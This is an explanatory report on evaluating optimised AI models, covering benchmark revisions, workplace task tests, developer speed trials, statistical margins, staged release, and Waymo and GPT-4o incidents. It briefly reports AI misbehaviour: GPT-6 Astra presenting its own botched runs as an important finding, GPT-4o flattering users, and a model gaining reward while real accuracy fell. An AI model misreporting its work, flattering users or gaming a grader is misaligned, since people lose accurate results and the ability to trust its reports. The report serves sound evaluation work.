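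| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to last. It was within five points of the leader on the older version of the test and more than 21 points behind on the newer one. A buyer who relied on the older scores might have thought the models were nearly interchangeable.

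It is tempting to blame SWE-2's training, which used RL on coding tasks, but another comparison points elsewhere. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for the model and for Kimi K3, the open model from which the company trained it:

| | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software tasks) | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% |
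| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (command-line tasks) | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% |

Cognition's training added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on every test, including the one on which the model did worst, so the gain carried over. The large gap on Terminal-Bench 4 was already present in Kimi K3, which had already been through a lot of RL for coding agents, so that earlier training may still have caused it. The easier tests may also have been too easy to show differences that existed all along.

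FrontierCode is harder as well as stricter, so the falls in the first table can't show how much code quality matters by itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* finds too little public information to judge the earlier version.

### Whole tasks at a research group

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

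The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

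A simple calculation shows how a score like this can rise for a long time before the work becomes usable. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, the model meets each one independently, and the employer accepts only work that meets all 20:

| Requirements met | Tasks accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The first 15 points of improvement add almost no usable work for this employer, but the last four more than double the amount. In practice, the pattern would be less extreme because requirements are not independent and a person can repair an imperfect draft. Fable 5.1 is already reliable enough to be useful on one of Epoch's tasks, making a simple chart. The team dropped that task from the test because the model usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates the work.

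Newer models did not change the overall conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, and none met the standard for an employee. The test comes from one small organisation, which used a handful of tasks and wrote the standard itself. But the result is good evidence that ranking first on a combined index of benchmarks does not yet mean a model can do a researcher's job unaided.

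### When a test understates ability

Scores can also be too low. In the 75 SWE-bench problems whose tests were too strict or too broad, the tests rejected correct fixes. An overly strict checker can also reject correct answers, as shown by the gap between strict and lenient accuracy in Du and colleagues' small mathematics model.

The scaffold a model runs in can matter even more. Moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a simple scaffold to one developed by the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly tripled its score on SWE-benchVerified, so testing it only with the simple scaffold would have greatly understated what it could do. Changes in scaffolds also make it risky to compare scores over time. Epoch AI made major improvements to its own SWE-bench scaffold in February 2026, which gave models tested after that date an advantage over those tested before.

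Usefulness at work can rise quickly too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, including architecture, video editing and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. When the test first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. These newer models also had better scaffolds, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models themselves. A client would benefit either way if the agent they hire has the same scaffold.

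Tests of unaided work also don't measure how much a model helps a person who supervises it. A colleague could have pointed out GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the answer limit and asked it to run the experiment again. Researchers have to study people at work to measure that help.

### Developers with and without AI

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach (2026) notes in a blog post.

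The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part before, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, the estimated cut was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks both estimates probably understate the benefit, because the tasks and people that gain most from AI were missing.

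Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one job like that and nine ordinary ones, each of which takes 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI:

- With all ten jobs in the trial, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about 50%.
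- Without the big job, AI cuts it from 18 hours to 17.1, a saving of 5%.

Other developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long any one task took. METR concludes that AI probably speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much.

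Asking people directly avoids these problems, but as in the first trial, their beliefs may not match what measurement would show. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked respondents how much AI had increased the value of their work, and they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's trial had measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey and the trial covered different groups, and value is not the same as speed, but METR has reasons to suspect that the survey answers are too high. One reason is that its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave lower figures than any other group it studied.

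Even an accurate figure for coding speed would cover only part of software development. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work. If coding takes 30% of the time and AI halves that, the whole job takes 85% as long as before. If AI wrote the code instantly, the job would still take 70% as long, unless AI also sped up planning, reviewing and testing.

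## How can an organisation judge an optimised model before and after deployment?

An organisation that wants to replace a working model with a newly trained one can do much of the testing itself. Each step below catches a different way in which a higher score can mislead:

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Collect fresh tasks from the organisation's own recent work | The model memorised a public benchmark, or improved at things the organisation doesn't need |
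| Run the previous model on the same tasks with the same settings | A change in the test looks like a change in the model |
| Add a second grader that ignores format | The model only learned to put answers where the first grader looks |
| Make several attempts at each task | The model sometimes succeeds but can't do so reliably |
| Include tasks that the training did not target | Training damaged other skills |
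| Repeat the test after every update | A later version loses the gain or brings back an old fault |

The settings used to run a model can reverse a test result. Verma trained a 14-billion-weight model that gained 16.7 points when it always chose its most likely next token, but lost 23.6 points with written reasoning switched on. An organisation should therefore test both the old and the optimised model with the settings it will use in deployment, instead of relying on a months-old score for the old model.

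An organisation should also score the model with a second grader that ignores format, because training may have optimised the model for the first. While Verma was training a model to search for answers, its reward held steady at about 0.50 as its real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The second grader should be a person or a model that reads the whole answer. A program that takes the last number in the text also ignores format, but it gives credit for numbers that match by chance. If the score rises only with the first grader, which requires a particular format, the model's answers are no better, but the gain is still useful to an organisation whose software needs that format.

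Running the model several times on the same tasks shows whether its failures are consistent. If it fails the same tasks every time, the organisation can send those tasks to a person. If its failures vary from one attempt to the next, trying again will often help, provided that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose an organisation gives each model 200 tasks. The old model solves 62% and the new one 70%. The usual 95% margin on the difference is

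margin = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.093

The gain is 8 points with a margin of about 9, so the true difference could be from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17, and the test does not show that the new model is better. With 1,000 tasks per model, the margin would fall to about 4 points, and the same 8-point gain would be convincing.

If both models attempt the same 200 tasks, the organisation can do better by comparing them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and these add noise to the two averages without helping to separate the models. Suppose the results are:

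- both models solve 114 tasks
- neither solves 50
- only the new model solves 26
- only the old model solves 10

The totals are still 140 and 124, or 70% and 62%. But the models disagree on only 36 tasks, and the margin now depends on those:

margin = 1.96 × √((36/200 − 0.08²)/200) = 0.058

| Comparison | Margin | Likely range of the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Averages, 200 tasks per model | 9.3 points | −1.3 to 17.3 |
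| Averages, 1,000 tasks per model | 4.1 points | 3.9 to 12.1 |
| Task by task, the same 200 tasks | 5.8 points | 2.2 to 13.8 |

The gain is now established without any extra tasks. The method helps less if the models succeed on very different tasks. With the same two totals, the result would be uncertain again if there were 68 or more tasks on which one model succeeded and the other failed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this comparison whenever two models take the same test, and warns against treating related tasks as independent. If a test asks ten questions about each of 20 contracts, a model that misreads one contract may get all ten of its questions wrong, so the 200 questions are not independent tasks. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping made the margin of error three times as wide.

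Running each task several times also reduces the noise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, four attempts per task narrow the margin of error on its score by about 30%. Even unlimited attempts would narrow it by only 42%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks the organisation chose. Five attempts at each of 200 tasks therefore give a less precise score than one attempt at each of 1,000.

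The organisation should choose the number of tasks before it starts. Comparing averages over 200 tasks per model would detect a true gain of 8 points only about 40% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which here takes about 550 tasks per model. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone program that makes this calculation. The program also corrects for running many comparisons at once, which matters when checking for damage to skills that training did not target. Without that correction, an organisation that checks ten unrelated skills at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if training changed nothing.

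Failing to detect a loss does not show that there was none, and the same is true of changes inside a model. If the original and optimised models both score 80% on 200 tasks outside the target, a comparison of averages can't rule out a loss of nearly 8 points. The organisation therefore needs enough tasks to exclude any loss it would not accept.

True margins of error are often wider than the formulas suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model tests report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as reported. It also describes a useful check, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If the test finds a clear difference between them, something is wrong with the test.

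Small tests are especially risky for choosing between versions. Verma first picked checkpoints using about 36 questions per subject, which gives each score a margin of error of about 16 points. The chosen model scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of other factual questions. With 500 questions in each set, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking. The scores probably fell partly because Verma had picked the version that scored highest partly by luck.

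### What access to the weights adds

A firm that holds the weights can keep the old model indefinitely and rerun it whenever the test changes. It can also read the exact probability of each possible answer. Miller shows that, for questions with one-word answers and no written reasoning, using these probabilities removes all the noise from random sampling.

An organisation can also compare activations before and after training to find behaviour that nobody thought to test. This works best after narrow fine-tuning. It can miss changes or produce false ones, so the organisation should treat a finding as a reason to write new tasks. For example, if the comparison reveals a feature linked to agreeing with users, the organisation can test whether the new model accepts more false statements, then ablate the feature to see whether the behaviour stops.

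A customer who reaches the model only through an interface has to do without most of this. They can compare the two models' replies, but can't look for a hidden behaviour that the test prompts never trigger. If the replies change, the customer may not know whether the supplier changed the weights, the hidden instructions or the surrounding software. The supplier may also withdraw the old model, which makes a direct comparison impossible. The customer can partly make up for these limits by using a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one, saving old replies, and asking for notice of changes.

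The customer's disadvantage is smaller than it sounds when the decision is whether to deploy. The customer can carry out all six steps in the first table through an interface, as long as both models are available, and those steps measure what the customer is paying for.

### Average outcomes and rare conditions

A model that passes these tests can still fail in situations that the tests rarely include. Its performance in those situations can differ greatly from its overall record, as with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company adjusted the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive and for crashes that people don't report to the police.

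An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, also found a large benefit. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Despite this lower average, Waymo had the higher crash rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own analysis shows 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, but it covers later years and a different kind of crash, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

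Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. The American Bazaar (2026) reports at least 13 cases in April and May, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled its cars, and gradually brought the rides back from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. At the end of November it was still working on a fix.

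The 82% figure could not have revealed this problem. Waymo's analysis covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a fair comparison. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

Even a measure that counted every mistake could hide a serious weakness. Suppose a fleet of cars makes a million trips, meets a closed lane on 200 of them, and handles half of those wrongly. The fleet makes 100 dangerous errors, yet 99.99% of its trips go well. Only a separate test of closed lanes would show the 50% failure rate.

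To show with 95% confidence that the cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures, the company would need about 300 closures in a row without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Encountering that many in ordinary driving would take 1.5 million trips and put real workers at risk. It makes more sense to begin with simulations and staged closures on a test track.

The test also has to cover different causes of the same mistake. According to the June recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A closure on an empty road would test only recognition. Testing the car's priorities requires adding another hazard to the staged closure, such as a truck moving into the car's lane.

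Past incidents are a good source of rare test cases. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier Waymo recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, gates, chains, utility poles and towed vehicles. A firm that uses a language model could build a similar list from complaints and near misses, then report the model's success rate for each kind of case.

### Staged release and retesting

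Some faults are too rare to find before release. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 users, but would appear about 50 times among five million users. In a staged release, the organisation gives the new version to a small share of users, looks for problems, and expands only if it finds none. It keeps the old version ready so it can switch back.

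Testing a model works only if the organisation measures the right thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Results had looked good both in its pre-release tests and in its A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, although a few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off.

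OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward during training. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company thinks the new reward weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. An A/B test based on what users like would tend to favour flattery too, however many people took part. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that OpenAI had told its testers to check tone and style but had not explicitly asked them to look for flattery. The company has since promised wider evaluations and more user testing before release.

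Retesting matters because a product can change while its name stays the same. Willison (2025) notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had already received five major updates. Smaller changes can affect results too. Verma once failed to reproduce a score and traced the problem to a software library update. Recording the exact model, instructions, settings and software versions makes such causes much easier to find.

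A fix also needs to be retested. Late in 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under federal investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the update. The update clearly did not solve the problem, though it may still have helped, because the cars may have met far more buses afterwards. Similarly, cars kept entering freeway construction zones after Waymo's changes in the spring.

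Long-run averages are a slow way to judge an update. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that Waymo's software keeps changing, so miles driven on older software may be a poor guide to today's cars. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that it checks every new version against separate safety criteria before release.

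Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison. A new version of Waymo's driving software would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before the company could be 95% confident that it was better than human drivers. The public average therefore can't show whether a week-old update is safe, and outsiders have to rely on Waymo's internal checks.

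### Costs and objections

Careful testing is expensive. Testing two models on 1,000 tasks, with four attempts at each, produces 8,000 answers. If a person needs six minutes to grade each answer, grading takes 800 hours. A model can grade most of them much more cheaply, but someone still has to check a random sample of its grades. The easiest way to reduce the work is to compare the models task by task, which can make hundreds of extra tasks unnecessary.

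*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes further obstacles to monitoring a model in service, including expense, a shortage of experts, users' privacy and records scattered across different systems. The report draws on three workshops on monitoring that the US standards institute NIST held in 2025 and on its review of the research. It is also hard to find out which of a model's answers were right once real users have them. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies and incident tracking, so an organisation that wants to monitor a model well has no settled standard to follow.

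Others object that caution also harms people. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be many times safer than human drivers if their use is to expand.

The RAND argument is strongest when an organisation must release a system everywhere or not at all. Waymo was able to restrict its system to certain roads instead. It took its driverless cars off the freeways, kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel, and continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.
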